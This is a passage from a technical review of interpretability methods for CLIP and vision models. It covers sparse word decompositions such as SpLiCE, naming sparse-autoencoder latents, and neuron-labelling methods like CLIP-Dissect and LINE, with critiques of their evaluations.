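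They consider linearity the most critical condition and tested it directly. They placed one image in the top left quarter of a blank canvas and another in the bottom right, embedded the result, and looked for the weights $w_a$ and $w_b$ that best rebuild it from the embeddings of the two separate images:

$$z_{ab}\approx w_a z_a+w_b z_b$$

On ImageNet the weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to the 0.5 each that a plain average would give. Two captions joined together gave 0.59 and 0.47. The fit was less impressive, with an average cosine of 0.76 for images and 0.88 for captions. A cosine of 0.76 leaves about 40% of the squared length unexplained, but it is still well above chance. Two arbitrary photographs have a cosine of around 0.3 in this model, so a weighted sum of two unrelated images would reach only about 0.37. CLIP is therefore roughly linear for two pictures side by side, but this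 test does not cover harder cases such as a dog wearing a hat.

### Accuracy survives better than direction

Bhalla and colleagues classified the rebuilt embeddings by comparing them with one sentence per class, as is usual for CLIP. Rebuilding each image's embedding from 20 to 35 words reduced accuracy only slightly on most datasets. The rebuilt embeddings often pointed no closer to the originals than embeddings built from 15,000 random vectors did, but classification was much more accurate with the words than with the random vectors.

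They attribute this to CLIP encoding non-semantic "noise" as well as meaning. Words capture only the meaning, so the reconstructed embedding points in a different direction from the original but still works well for classification.

This calls for some caution, because the classifier chooses between classes $a$ and $b$ using only the sign of $\hat z\cdot(t_a-t_b)$, where $\hat z$ is the rebuilt embedding and $t_a$ and $t_b$ are the embeddings of the class sentences. Errors perpendicular to the differences between sentence embeddings have no effect. A dictionary of text embeddings is well suited to preserving exactly the part of an image that other text embeddings pick out. A visual pattern with no short name would count as noise in this test, even if it were meaningful. Classifiers trained on the decompositions could detect such a loss, but the ones Bhalla and colleagues trained on CIFAR100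 scored 0.95 whether images had 3 words or 117, so their scores barely depend on how much the words convey.

On the rival reading, the words miss part of what CLIP represents. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, hold this view and prove a lower bound on the error. Let $C^*$ be the matrix of true concepts, $C_W$ the matrix of words, and $A=Z^*C^{*\top}$ the embeddings. If every linear combination of the words stays at least $\delta$ away from the true concepts, then for any weights $Z$

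$$\|A-ZC_W^{\top}\|_F\ \ge\ \sigma_k(Z^*)\,\delta$$

where $\sigma_k(Z^*)$ is the smallest singular value of the true weights. However, 15,000 word vectors almost certainly span a space of 512 dimensions. Unrestricted combinations of them can then reproduce any concept exactly, which makes $\delta$ zero and the bound empty. The real constraint on SpLiCE is that it may use only a few words and no negative weights, and the theorem does not model either restriction. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed 512 words per image, as many as the embedding has coordinates, the rebuilt embeddings matched CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet and slightly exceeded it on CIFAR100.

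Later retests of SpLiCE are more informative. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, ran it at its default settings on the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. Gordon, Levi and Gilboa (2026), in *SCoCCA*, tested it with a larger vision transformer on 500 ImageNet classes, using a concept bank made from the class names.

| Test by | Dataset | CLIP | SpLiCE |
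|---|---|---|---|
| Bhalla and colleagues | STL10 (10 object classes) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| | SUN397 (scenes) | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| | Caltech101 (objects) | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| | VOC2007 (objects) | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Ozdemir and colleagues | Places365 (scenes) | 0.362 | 0.282 |
| | CIFAR-100 (objects) | 0.408 | 0.270 |
| | ImageNet-1k | 0.530 | 0.300 |
| | CUB (bird species) | 0.474 | 0.070 |
| Gordon and colleagues | ImageNet, 500 classes | 0.75 | 0.48 |

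The scores from Ozdemir and colleagues are harmonic means of the accuracies on two groups of classes, so they are comparable only with each other. The losses are smallest for scenes and largest for bird species, where almost all the information that separates the classes is lost. Noise would not produce this pattern. Bhalla and colleagues saw a milder form of it on ImageNet, where many classes are animals that one or two common words cannot describe, such as the red-breasted merganser. Adding the class names to the dictionary raised accuracy significantly, but this does not fully solve the problem. Gordon and colleagues had the class names in their bank and still measured a large loss, with a reconstruction cosine of 0.58. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that an SAE with a learned dictionary can reach 0.99.

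*Sparse CLIP* (2026) cites experiments with SAEs trained on CLIP's shared space, in which most latents were active only for images or only for texts. Images may therefore carry many features that no text activates, and no list of words would cover those. But the modality gap could also produce this pattern by causing the SAE to learn the same concept twice, once for images and once for texts.

The bird results are hard to explain unless the words leave out details that help tell classes apart, though part of what they leave out may well be noise.

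### What the design choices contribute

Bhalla and colleagues changed one design choice at a time and measured accuracy and reconstruction on CIFAR100, and how close the chosen words were to those in human captions on MSCOCO. Removing the centring step worsened all three measures. Allowing negative weights improved reconstruction slightly but moved the words away from the captions, because negative weights often went to things absent from the image. Using a dictionary of concepts written by a language model reduced both accuracy and reconstruction quality.

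The source of the words mattered less. The 10,000 most common words in MSCOCO captions did almost as well as those from LAION. Cutting either list to 5,000 lowered accuracy but left the reconstruction cosine unchanged. Adding common words evidently does not help recover the missing part of the direction, which fits the noise explanation. Rarer and more specific terms might still help.

In a user study, participants saw 20 random ImageNet images that the models had classified correctly, each with the six most important concepts from two methods, and rated the concepts from 1 to 5. SpLiCE's concepts scored significantly higher than those of two concept bottleneck methods for relevance to the image and informativeness. The study shows that people like these explanations, but participants did not mark individual words as right or wrong. The study also left out misclassified images, where odd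 words seem most likely.

Bhalla and colleagues also used SpLiCE to find patterns in datasets that can be checked against the images. They decomposed every image in CIFAR100's "woman" and "man" classes and added up the weights. "Bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten strongest concepts for women, while the only clothing in the top 50 for men was "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". When they looked through the 600 images in the "woman" class, they found at least 70 that showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. "Lilac flowers" ranked high for ImageNet's monarch butterflies, and nearly half of the validation images in that class contain purple flowers. Because each weight belongs to a word, setting a weight to zero removes that concept, as they did with glasses in the CelebA dataset of faces.

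### Words for things that are not in the image

For ImageNet's "kimono" class, SpLiCE's seventh most common concept was "doll", although every picture in the class showed a real person. The dictionary entry is named correctly by construction, since it is CLIP's embedding of the word "doll". The solver used it because CLIP places people in kimonos near dolls, and Bhalla and colleagues suspect a bias in CLIP or its training captions. SpLiCE therefore avoids the wrong names that SAE latents can have, but it can still assign an image a word that doesn't describe it.

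The solver can also make this error without any bias in CLIP. Suppose the foggy bridge is again at $(0.8,0.6)$, but "fog" is missing from the dictionary and the closest remaining word is "lake", at $(0.6,0.8)$, which overlaps with "bridge" because the two often appear together. With $\lambda=0.25$, the weights are now 0.19 for "bridge" and 0.59 for "lake". "Lake" is the main word in the description although the picture contains no lake, and "bridge" has lost two-thirds of its weight. The error can't be detected from the quality of the reconstruction, whose cosine with the image is 0.998, slightly higher than the 0.997 obtained with the two correct words.

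When Gordon and colleagues searched MSCOCO for the images with the highest SpLiCE weight on "microwave", they got pictures of whole kitchens. For "traffic light", some results were ordinary roads or stop signs.

Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, encountered the problem with text embeddings. Prompt learning replaces the words of a prompt such as "A photo of a" with vectors tuned to improve classification, and they used SpLiCE's procedure to interpret the result. Before tuning, the satellite-image class "Annual Crop Land" had high weights on "farmland" and "crops". After tuning, both words fell below the top 100, and "defend" and "baseman" rose into the top 10. The reconstruction needed about 450 words to reach a cosine of 0.98, and they warn that this figure does not show that the top ten words are reliable. Some of the change may come from the solver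 rather than the prompt, since correlated words can replace one another in the lasso.

Even an accurate word can mislead a reader. "Benefit" was the fifth most common concept for ImageNet's face powder class, which makes sense only to someone who knows that Benefit is a cosmetics brand visible in the pictures.

### Later methods

SpLiCE is slow because it solves a new optimization problem for every image. Ozdemir and colleagues timed it at 339 milliseconds per image, about 59 times as long as CLIP alone. Their own method, EZPC, adds almost no time because it learns a single matrix $A$ that turns any embedding into concept scores. Training starts with $A$ set to the text embeddings of several thousand phrases. One loss term keeps $A$ close to those embeddings, and another keeps the class predictions close to CLIP's. EZPC scores 0.481 on ImageNet and 0.465 on CUB. Each class's score is the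 sum of its concepts' contributions, so the explanation matches the computation exactly. The concepts can still be wrong for the image. Explanations for pictures of the sea include "a hammock", and those for the cardinal, a red bird, include "a pack of dholes".

Other successors don't use a fixed dictionary. SCoCCA also centres images and texts separately, then applies canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions along which paired image and text embeddings vary together. It reaches a reconstruction cosine of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.74, but it performs best with about half of its concepts active, which is too many to read. Its directions don't come with names, so it names them by matching them with the average images of known classes. *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (2025) also works with directions from image embeddings, and uses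 text only to produce provisional labels and to interpret the results.

PCBM-ReD, introduced in *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026), combines SAEs with a dictionary of words. The method first trains an SAE on CLIP's image embeddings and collects the images that activate each latent most. A multimodal model describes the features that identify what each image shows, and a language model condenses these descriptions into candidate phrases such as "white bellies". The language model then rates each phrase from 1 to 10 for being visible, useful for telling classes apart and free of shortcuts such as the background. From the highly rated phrases, a greedy algorithm adds one at a time, choosing those whose text embeddings best reconstruct a sample of images and skipping any that is a linear combination of earlier picks. Each image is then represented as a sparse sum of the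 chosen phrases, and a linear classifier uses only that sum.

PCBM-ReD doesn't use the SAE after the labelling step. Its dictionary holds the text embedding of "white bellies", not the decoder direction that led to that phrase. A mislabelled latent therefore does less damage than in DN-CBM, where the wrong name would stay attached to the direction. In PCBM-ReD it only adds a phrase that may be useless, and the later steps can discard it.

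PCBM-ReD is nearly as accurate as a linear classifier on the full embeddings, averaging 86.97% over 11 datasets against the classifier's 87.38%. With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, it averages 76.88% on three datasets, compared with 74.49% for DN-CBM. These results show that the weighted sums of phrase embeddings preserve what the classifier needs, but they are weak evidence that the phrases are true of the images, because any set of vectors that reconstructed the embeddings equally well would give the same accuracy. Gong and colleagues also don't restrict the sign of the weights, so a phrase can have a negative weight in an image's description, which SpLiCE doesn't allow.

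The better evidence for the phrases comes from 39 volunteers, who rated whether the concepts were visible features, described the image faithfully and had a causal link to the predicted class. They preferred PCBM-ReD's phrases to those a language model generated without image input and to those from a version of PCBM-ReD without the rating step. Gong and colleagues expect the labels to be weaker in specialised fields such as skin tumours, where general multimodal models lack the vocabulary to describe the images.

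## Naming a latent from the images that activate it most

One way to name a latent is to run the model on a large collection of images, called the probe set, and name the latent after what the most strongly activating images have in common. A name is a claim about which images activate the latent, so the activations are the most direct evidence for it. Nearest-word naming relies on the decoder direction, but a separate matrix, the encoder, determines when the latent fires. Training pushes the encoder and decoder towards agreement but doesn't guarantee it.

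Naming a latent from the images that activate it most also works where there is no text embedding to compare with. The middle layers of CLIP's vision transformer don't share an embedding space with text, and DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images, has no text encoder. PCBM-ReD labels its latents from images, but most such methods were first developed to name ordinary neurons, and many of their published scores are for neurons rather than SAE latents.

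### From labelled pixels to written descriptions

Bau and colleagues automated the procedure in 2017 with Network Dissection. They assembled Broden, a dataset in which every image has pixel-by-pixel labels from a fixed list of concepts. Network Dissection marks the places where unit $k$ reaches the top 0.5% of its activations, which gives a mask $M_k(x)$ for each image $x$. It then compares this mask with $L_c(x)$, the pixels labelled with concept $c$:

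$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The unit gets the concept as its name if this intersection over union (IoU) exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient. If the unit and the concept each cover 100 pixels, eight shared pixels are enough. The fixed list of concepts is a more serious restriction, because adding a concept means labelling it by hand in every image.

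Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the list with free text. Their method, MILAN, represents a unit by its 15 top-activating images, with a mask over each to show where the unit was active. To learn how people describe such sets, they showed the images for 20,000 units from seven vision models to three people each, and trained a captioning model on the 60,000 answers. MILAN then picks the description $d$ that maximises

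$$\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d)$$

where $E$ is the set of masked images. The first term is high for a description that people would give to these images, and the second lowers the score of one that they would give to almost anything. With $\lambda=1$ the sum is the pointwise mutual information between description and images, but at that setting the text becomes disfluent because the penalty also discourages words such as "the". Hernandez and colleagues therefore use 0.2.

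Hernandez and colleagues compared the results with human descriptions using BERTScore, which measures text similarity. On four networks not used in training, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, its captioning model without the penalty between 0.27 and 0.34, and Network Dissection between 0.21 and 0.25. MILAN could make severe mistakes on unfamiliar material, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes, and it sometimes produced only vague phrases like "similar color patterns". They present these scores as a sanity check, not as evidence that the method is reliable, and the human descriptions are an imperfect standard.

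### Choosing the word that fits the activations

CLIP made it possible to drop the human labels. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, let CLIP estimate how well each word fits each image in the probe set, then look for the word whose estimates best match the unit's activations. CLIP serves only as the judge here, so the unit can belong to any vision model. The procedure has three steps:

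1. Embed $N$ probe images and $M$ words with CLIP, and store all their dot products in an $N\times M$ matrix.
2. Run the same images through the model under study and record the unit's activation on each, averaged over the image.
3. Compare the list of activations with each word's column of the matrix, and choose the most similar word.

The obvious measure for the last step is the cosine between the two lists, but it performed poorly. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. The measure that worked best, SoftWPMI, resembles MILAN's objective:

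$$\sum_{x}\log\Big(1+p(x\in B)\,\big(p(t\mid x)-1\big)\Big)-\lambda\log p(t)$$

Here $B$ is the set of images that strongly activate the unit, $p(x\in B)$ is a soft membership between 0 and 1, and $p(t\mid x)$ is the probability, derived from the CLIP matrix, that word $t$ fits image $x$. An image with membership 0 adds $\log 1=0$ to the word's score, while one with membership 1 adds $\log p(t\mid x)$, so a single strongly activating image that the word fits badly can greatly lower the score. At a membership of 0.1, the same bad fit adds only about $\log 0.9$, a much smaller penalty.

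CLIP-Dissect named all the neurons in five layers of ResNet-50 in four minutes. Oikarinen and Weng tested it on a classifier's output neurons, whose correct names are the class names, and used a sentence encoder to measure the similarity between the assigned and correct names. The similarity was 0.53 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.30 for Network Dissection and 0.28 for MILAN. Even when restricted to Broden's images and concepts, without the pixel labels, CLIP-Dissect found the exact class name for 58% of a scene classifier's output neurons, compared with 44% for Network Dissection with the labels. They also examined 500 random neurons, most of which have no known correct name, and judged 65.5% of the assigned names a good match.

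The same experiments show how much the vocabulary and the probe images matter. Cutting the vocabulary from 20,000 words to 3,000 lowered the similarity from 0.53 to 0.42. Keeping all 20,000 words but replacing the ImageNet probe images with the small pictures of CIFAR100 lowered it to 0.37. If a probe set lacks what a unit responds to, some images will still activate the unit more than the rest, and it will get a name that fits those images.

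SemanticLens, which Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, is closer to nearest-word naming. It crops a unit's top-activating images to the part that matters for the activation, embeds the crops with CLIP and averages them:

$$\vartheta=\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal E}\mathcal F(x)$$

where $\mathcal E$ is the set of crops and $\mathcal F$ is CLIP's image encoder. The unit gets the word whose embedding has the highest cosine with $\vartheta$, or no name if the similarity falls below a threshold. Averaging blurs out the accidental backgrounds of single pictures, and on ImageNet the average had settled by about 30 images. Dreyer and colleagues tested neurons but note that the method also applies to SAEs. Because every unit becomes a vector in CLIP's space, a user can also search in the other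 direction, typing a phrase to find the units nearest to it.

If half of a latent's top images show cats and half show cars, their average embedding lies between the two groups, and the nearest word may describe neither. Averaging also keeps the component that all image embeddings share, which can bias the choice of word, as it can for decoder directions. Dreyer and colleagues subtract the unit's similarity to an empty text template and report more faithful labels. In their formula, however, this term is the same for every word, so it can affect whether a unit's best word clears the threshold but not which word is best.

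### Writing a description

A method that chooses names from a fixed vocabulary can only return names on that list, however it scores them. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), Bai, Iyer and colleagues argue that single words are often too crude to describe neurons in the intermediate layers. Their method, Describe-and-Dissect, uses general-purpose models to write a description and needs no training. It adds crops of the most active image regions to the probe set, selects the images and crops that activate the neuron most, and captions each with the image-to-text model BLIP. GPT-3.5 then generates five candidate descriptions of what most of the captions share.

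A text-to-image model then generates ten images of each candidate, and the network under study processes them all. Each candidate's score combines how high its images rank by activation with how much they resemble the original top images, as measured by CLIP. This final step can catch a description that fits the captions but whose images do not activate the neuron. In a crowdsourced comparison, people chose this method's description as the best more than twice as often as the next best method's.

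In this pipeline, GPT-3.5 receives BLIP's captions rather than the images, so the name can't include a property that the captions leave out. The captions would probably mention a dog, for example, but not that the pictures are all slightly out of focus. A model that accepts several images at once removes this limitation.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*. They trained an SAE with 131,072 latents on layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a language model that accepts images, and used the larger LLaVA-OV-72B to name the latents. For each latent, they averaged the activation over an image's 576 patches and picked the five images with the highest averages from a pool of 46,684. They blacked out all but the most active patches and asked the larger model for the common pattern. The model could also reply that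 it found none.

A small language model shortens the explanation to a phrase such as "train tracks". A segmentation system then marks the regions of the image that fit the phrase, and the name's score is the IoU between these regions and the latent's active patches. The average IoU over 5,000 latents was 0.20, but it was 0.005 when Zhang and colleagues replaced the top images with random ones. The CLIP similarity between explanation and image was 23.6, compared with 18.2 for random images.

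| Type of concept | IoU | CLIP score | CLIP score, random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| scene | 0.20 | 24.4 | 18.1 |
| object | 0.19 | 24.0 | 18.2 |
| part | 0.21 | 23.5 | 18.1 |
| material | 0.39 | 24.1 | 18.1 |
| texture | 0.21 | 20.9 | 18.4 |
| colour | 0.10 | 20.3 | 19.6 |

The random baseline is easy to beat because a sparse latent is inactive on most random images, so its overlap with any outline will be close to zero whatever the name. The IoU of 0.20 is hard to interpret because a correct name can have a low IoU. For example, a latent that is active only on the wheels of trains would overlap little with the outline of "train wheels" if it fired on only a few patches of each wheel. Zhang and colleagues found that explanations with low IoU were often accurate. Their human check is more informative, though small. Two experts judged 60 explanations and found 75% consistent with the active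 regions, while GPT-4o accepted 89% of 600. GPT-4o's higher acceptance rate matters for the many studies that have no human raters.

### What the steps of the recipe change

The pipeline of Zhang and colleagues has become the common recipe. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, write it out for SAEs in general. With $f_i^{\,j}(I)$ for the activation of latent $i$ on patch $j$ of image $I$, and $P$ patches per image, each image gets the score

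$$S_i(I)=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}f_i^{\,j}(I)$$

The $k$ images with the highest scores form the set $\mathcal T_i^k$. A multimodal model, called the explainer, then generates the name from this set and a prompt. Each of these steps can affect the name.

Averaging a latent's activation over patches favours things that cover more of the image. Suppose a latent reaches an activation of 10 on the six patches that cover a small bird, and an activation of 1 on 120 patches of foliage in another image. With 576 patches per image, the averages are 0.10 for the bird and 0.21 for the foliage, so the foliage ranks higher although the latent responds ten times as strongly to the bird. Ranking images by their strongest patch would reverse the order, but a stray high activation on a single patch could then put an image at the top.

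Using more images to name a latent makes accidental similarities among them less likely. If something irrelevant appears in half of the images that activate a latent, it will appear in all five of a random selection about once in 32 times. If this were true of every latent in a dictionary of 8,192, about 256 of them would get a misleading set of images. With 25 images it would almost never happen by chance, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses that many when it has GPT-5.5 name the latents. However, images further down the list activate the latent less and may show its meaning less clearly.

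Researchers also differ in how they show the explainer where a latent is active. Ferrando and colleagues compared black masks over the inactive patches with heatmaps over the whole image, using five images per latent. Their SAEs had 8,192 latents and were trained on middle layers of the vision encoders in the vision-language models Gemma 3 and InternVL3. They report the AUC on generated images as well as the IoU and the CLIP score.

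| Encoder | Images shown with | IoU | CLIP score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | masks | 0.211 | 0.190 | 0.723 |
| | heatmaps | 0.198 | 0.187 | 0.791 |
| InternVL3 | masks | 0.224 | 0.199 | 0.768 |
| | heatmaps | 0.201 | 0.187 | 0.775 |

Masks do better on IoU and the CLIP score, probably because both measure how well the name fits the active region, which is all that a masked image shows. Heatmaps do better on AUC, probably because it depends on whole generated scenes. Neither presentation is better in general, but heatmaps add the risk that the explainer names a neighbouring object. (Ferrando and colleagues' main proposal is a form of steering that needs no images.) *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) uses a presentation between the two for the latents of an image generator, painting the active regions blue. Gemini 2.0 Flash writes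 the name and then judges whether individual images fit it.

Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) argue in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* that masks remove too much context. They reran the pipeline of Zhang and colleagues on 5,000 latents and compared it with a version whose explainer also reads the question and answer accompanying each image in the dataset. To test each name, they ranked all the names by CLIP similarity to the images that produced it. The share of names that ranked first for their own images rose from 15% in the original pipeline to 45% in the new version, and the share in the top five rose from 31% to 79%.

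However, the added text also made the explainer more selective. The original pipeline produced 1,391 visual names, while the new one produced 470, plus 132 for latents that respond to the same concept in images and text. A name has fewer competitors in the smaller pool, and the latents that still get a name may be the easiest to name. If the percentages apply to these counts, about 210 of the original pipeline's names ranked first, compared with between 210 and 270 of the new one's. On that reading, most of the improvement comes from leaving doubtful latents unnamed, which is useful, rather than from naming latents better. A complete run took Lanza and colleagues about 30 hours on two H100 GPUs, or 43 GPU-seconds per latent, including the naming from text and the evaluation.

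Another version of the method converts the images to text before passing them to the explainer. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, divide each image into a grid and caption every cell. A language model reads the captions for five top-activating images, along with the latent's activation in each cell on a scale from 0 to 10, and infers the concept. Its input therefore includes the parts of each image that do not activate the latent, which a mask would hide. As with Describe-and-Dissect, the disadvantage is that the name can include only what the captions mention.

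The captions can also be used to test the name patch by patch. A second language model reads the name and the captions for five other top images and five random ones, then predicts the activation in every cell. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Chiaburu and colleagues validated the score in a user study and applied it to SAEs for several encoders, including DINOv2. The usual measures of SAE quality, such as sparsity, reconstruction error and the MonoSemanticity score, didn't correlate with this score or with one another, so a researcher can't choose an SAE by one of them and assume its latents will be easy to name.

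### Proposing, testing and revising

Unlike these methods, which all choose a name in one pass, *LINE* uses the scores of earlier guesses to make new ones. It first measures how strongly a neuron responds to real images of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then starts a list of scored concepts with the five best class names and five random ones. In each of ten rounds, the language model Llama 3.1 8B uses the list to propose a new concept, and the image generator SDXL makes five images of it. *LINE* adds the concept to the list, with the neuron's average activation on those images as its score. Finally, the language model proposes a broader concept that unites the top three, and the highest-scoring concept on the list becomes the name.

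The language model is given no images, so it has to infer from the scores alone that "strawberry" and "cherry" might point to red fruit. For one neuron in a scene classifier, the scoreboard began with "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. "Flat surface" scored 0.11, but in the third round the model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46 and remained the highest-scoring label.

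The paper compares the method with CLIP-Dissect, Describe-and-Dissect and INVERT, which picks the label whose images a neuron best separates from all others. The figures below are averages over neurons from six networks. The AUC is from CoSy's test on generated images, and the correlation is with SigLIP's estimates on real images.

| Method | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| *LINE* | 0.95 | 0.047 |
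| *LINE*, starting scoreboard only | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

The lead in AUC is large, but the search maximises activation on SDXL images, which is also what the benchmark measures. When the search used a different generator, FLUX, the AUC fell to 0.93, still well above the older methods. The starting scoreboard, which only tests ten ImageNet class names with generated images and keeps the best, already beats every older method on both measures. The ten rounds of revision add 0.05 to the AUC and almost nothing to the correlation, which was higher without them on three of the six networks. The search produced the winning name for only a quarter of the neurons.

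All the correlations are tiny, and even the best average means that a name accounts for less than 1% of the variation in a neuron's activation. This may be partly because SigLIP's estimates are uncalibrated and because neurons often respond to several things. Describe-and-Dissect had the highest correlation on both networks trained to recognise scenes, but a bug in its cropping code lowered its results on the two vision transformers. *LINE* attributes the rest of Describe-and-Dissect's weak results to the crops, which can be hard to recognise and lead to vague descriptions such as "various perched creatures".

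The paper lists neurons with several meanings among the method's limitations. Because the search follows the highest score, it tends to explore one meaning and miss the others. In the weightlifting example, "pool table" had the highest score at the start. The second round followed it up with "flat surface", which scored badly, and every later round proposed something to do with weights or bars. The summary step combined both meanings into "table-based exercise", which scored 0.66. Joining the three best entries with "and" raised the correlation for both ImageNet-trained ResNet classifiers, from 0.081 to 0.111 for ResNet-50. This suggests that the top entries on the scoreboard often describe a neuron more fully than the single name does, though the joined names can be clumsy or consist of synonyms.

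SAE latents should suffer less from this weakness to the extent that they have single meanings, but they could make the search harder to start. The method failed to find a neuron's response to graduation attire, partly because the ImageNet labels on its starting scoreboard were uncorrelated with that response. A neuron's scores usually differ at least slightly even among unrelated concepts, but a sparse latent may be zero on all of them, which would leave the language model with ten equal scores and no information about what to try next. The top-activating images would provide that information, but the search doesn't use them.

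The search is also slow. It takes 381 to 534 seconds per neuron, and image generation accounts for 88% of that time. At this rate, a dictionary of 8,192 latents would take one GPU 36 to 51 days.

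## Whether the nearest word describes the latent

Nearest-word naming takes seconds, while a search like *LINE*'s takes weeks, but even a meaningless direction has a nearest word. Zaigrajew and colleagues guard against this with strict thresholds, which leave valid names for only 140 of the 6,144 latents in one SAE, or 2.3%. The thresholds also reject some correct names, so the share of latents with a fitting word is probably higher, but we can't tell how much higher from the cosines alone.

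Captions can pass through the same SAE as images, which gives an easy way to check a latent's name. Zaigrajew and colleagues show this check for a latent named "smile", whose cosine with the word is 0.59. The captions that activate it most include "person with a lovely smile", and the photographs show people smiling. A name that fits both the captions and the photographs is better supported than one based on the cosine alone.

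### When the list lacks the word

A latent's name depends heavily on which other words are in the vocabulary. Two DN-CBM latents named "bridges" became "prague" and "lisbon" when that word was removed. Rao and colleagues also report two latents named "tree", which became "christmas tree" and "tree in field" with a larger vocabulary, and "ornaments" and "branches" with a smaller one.

Some of these substitutes are worse than others. Ornaments and branches are at least visible in the pictures, but "prague" is wrong for most arch bridges. Even the false names preserve a distinction that "bridges" had lost, so the directions were evidently more precise than the available words. The example also shows that a word can be close to a direction in CLIP without describing anything that activates the latent. This can happen because CLIP was trained on web images and their accompanying text, which often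 gives the place or occasion instead of describing the picture.

Rao and colleagues chose these pairs by hand and had seen the images before they added the phrases. They do not report how many of their 8,192 latents would get a better name from a longer list. Adding every two-word combination of the 20,000 words would give 400 million candidates. Near-duplicates would then be a problem, because many phrases would fit a latent about equally well. Accidental matches would be a smaller problem, because the highest cosine expected between a random direction in 1,024 dimensions and any candidate would rise only from about 0.13 to about 0.19.

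Latents in large dictionaries often share names, whatever the naming method. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe et al., 2025) trained an SAE with 30,000 latents on CLIP and labelled them from their top-activating images. It kept 17,455 latents that were active often enough to study, and reports 5,363 different labels. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng et al., 2025) labelled 65,536 latents with CLIP-Dissect. The labels used only 5,596 of the 20,000 common words on its list, or about 12 latents per word.

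A word can go unused even when the SAE represents its concept, because each latent gets only one word and the word's plural or a synonym may always score slightly higher. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore conclude too much when they take the unused words as concepts that the SAE fails to represent. In the DN-CBM experiment, "bridges" would have gone unused once "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" were added to the list, although neither latent had changed. The share of words in use also falls as lists grow longer and more repetitive, from 96% for the 1,197 concepts of Broden to 28% for the 20,000 words. The SAE may lack some of the missing concepts, but this count doesn't distinguish them from words that scored slightly lower than a similar word.

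### What the modality gap does to the ranking

What all words share cannot change their ranking, but what a decoder direction shares with images in general can favour some words over others. The size of this effect depends on how the words are spread along the gap. Let $g$ be a vector of length 1 that points from the texts' region towards the images', and split a decoder direction into a part along $g$ and a remainder $q$:

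$$p=q+\beta g,\qquad p\cdot t_v=q\cdot t_v+\beta\,(g\cdot t_v)$$

Here $t_v$ is the embedding of word $v$, scaled to length 1. Words closer to the images' region have a higher $g\cdot t_v$, which gives them an advantage that grows with $\beta$.

Suppose a latent responds to lighthouses, and $q\cdot t_v$ is 0.30 for "lighthouse" and 0.26 for "pics". Let $g\cdot t_v$ be −0.3 for "lighthouse" and −0.2 for "pics", a word that suits photographs in general. With $\beta=0.2$ the totals are 0.24 and 0.22, and the latent is correctly named "lighthouse". With $\beta=0.6$ they are 0.12 and 0.14, and it is named "pics". The same few generic words would then be the names of many unrelated latents.

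Subtracting the SAE's bias $b$ from the text embeddings, as Zaigrajew and colleagues do, does not remove this error. The cosine becomes

$$\cos(p,\,t_v-b)=\frac{p\cdot t_v-p\cdot b}{\|p\|\,\|t_v-b\|}$$

Subtracting the bias $b$ from each word embedding $t_v$ changes the numerator of the cosine similarity by the same amount for every word. Only the length $\|t_v-b\|$ can therefore alter the order, and it is shorter for words closer to the bias. If the bias lies near the average image, as it often does, the subtraction raises positive scores most for the generic words that already had an advantage. Removing the component along $g$ from the decoder directions would address this more directly. SpLiCE does something similar when it centres images and words separately.

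How large $\beta$ is in practice is a question for measurement. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on 600,000 embeddings from the COCO dataset for four models, including CLIP and SigLIP. They gave each latent a modality score, the share of its activation that comes from images:

$$m_c=\frac{\mathbb E_{\text{img}}[z_c]}{\mathbb E_{\text{img}}[z_c]+\mathbb E_{\text{txt}}[z_c]}$$

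Most scores were near 0 or 1, so most latents were active almost exclusively on texts or on images. Papadimitriou and colleagues then projected embeddings onto each latent's direction and tested how well the projections separated images from texts. In CLIP, a substantial share of directions did little better than chance, so $\beta$ is small for them. But the directions that separated the two almost perfectly tended to belong to the latents with the highest average activation. The distortion is therefore probably worst for the latents that contribute most to reconstructions.

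A latent can be inactive on text even when its direction is almost unrelated to the gap, because the encoder sets low scores to zero. If a latent scores 0.30 on photographs of dogs and 0.25 on captions about dogs, a cut-off at 0.27 makes it inactive on all of those captions. Papadimitriou and colleagues explain the many one-sided latents this way. Their explanation weakens the case that such latents represent something words cannot express. It also means that a latent's inactivity on a word is poor evidence against that word as a name.

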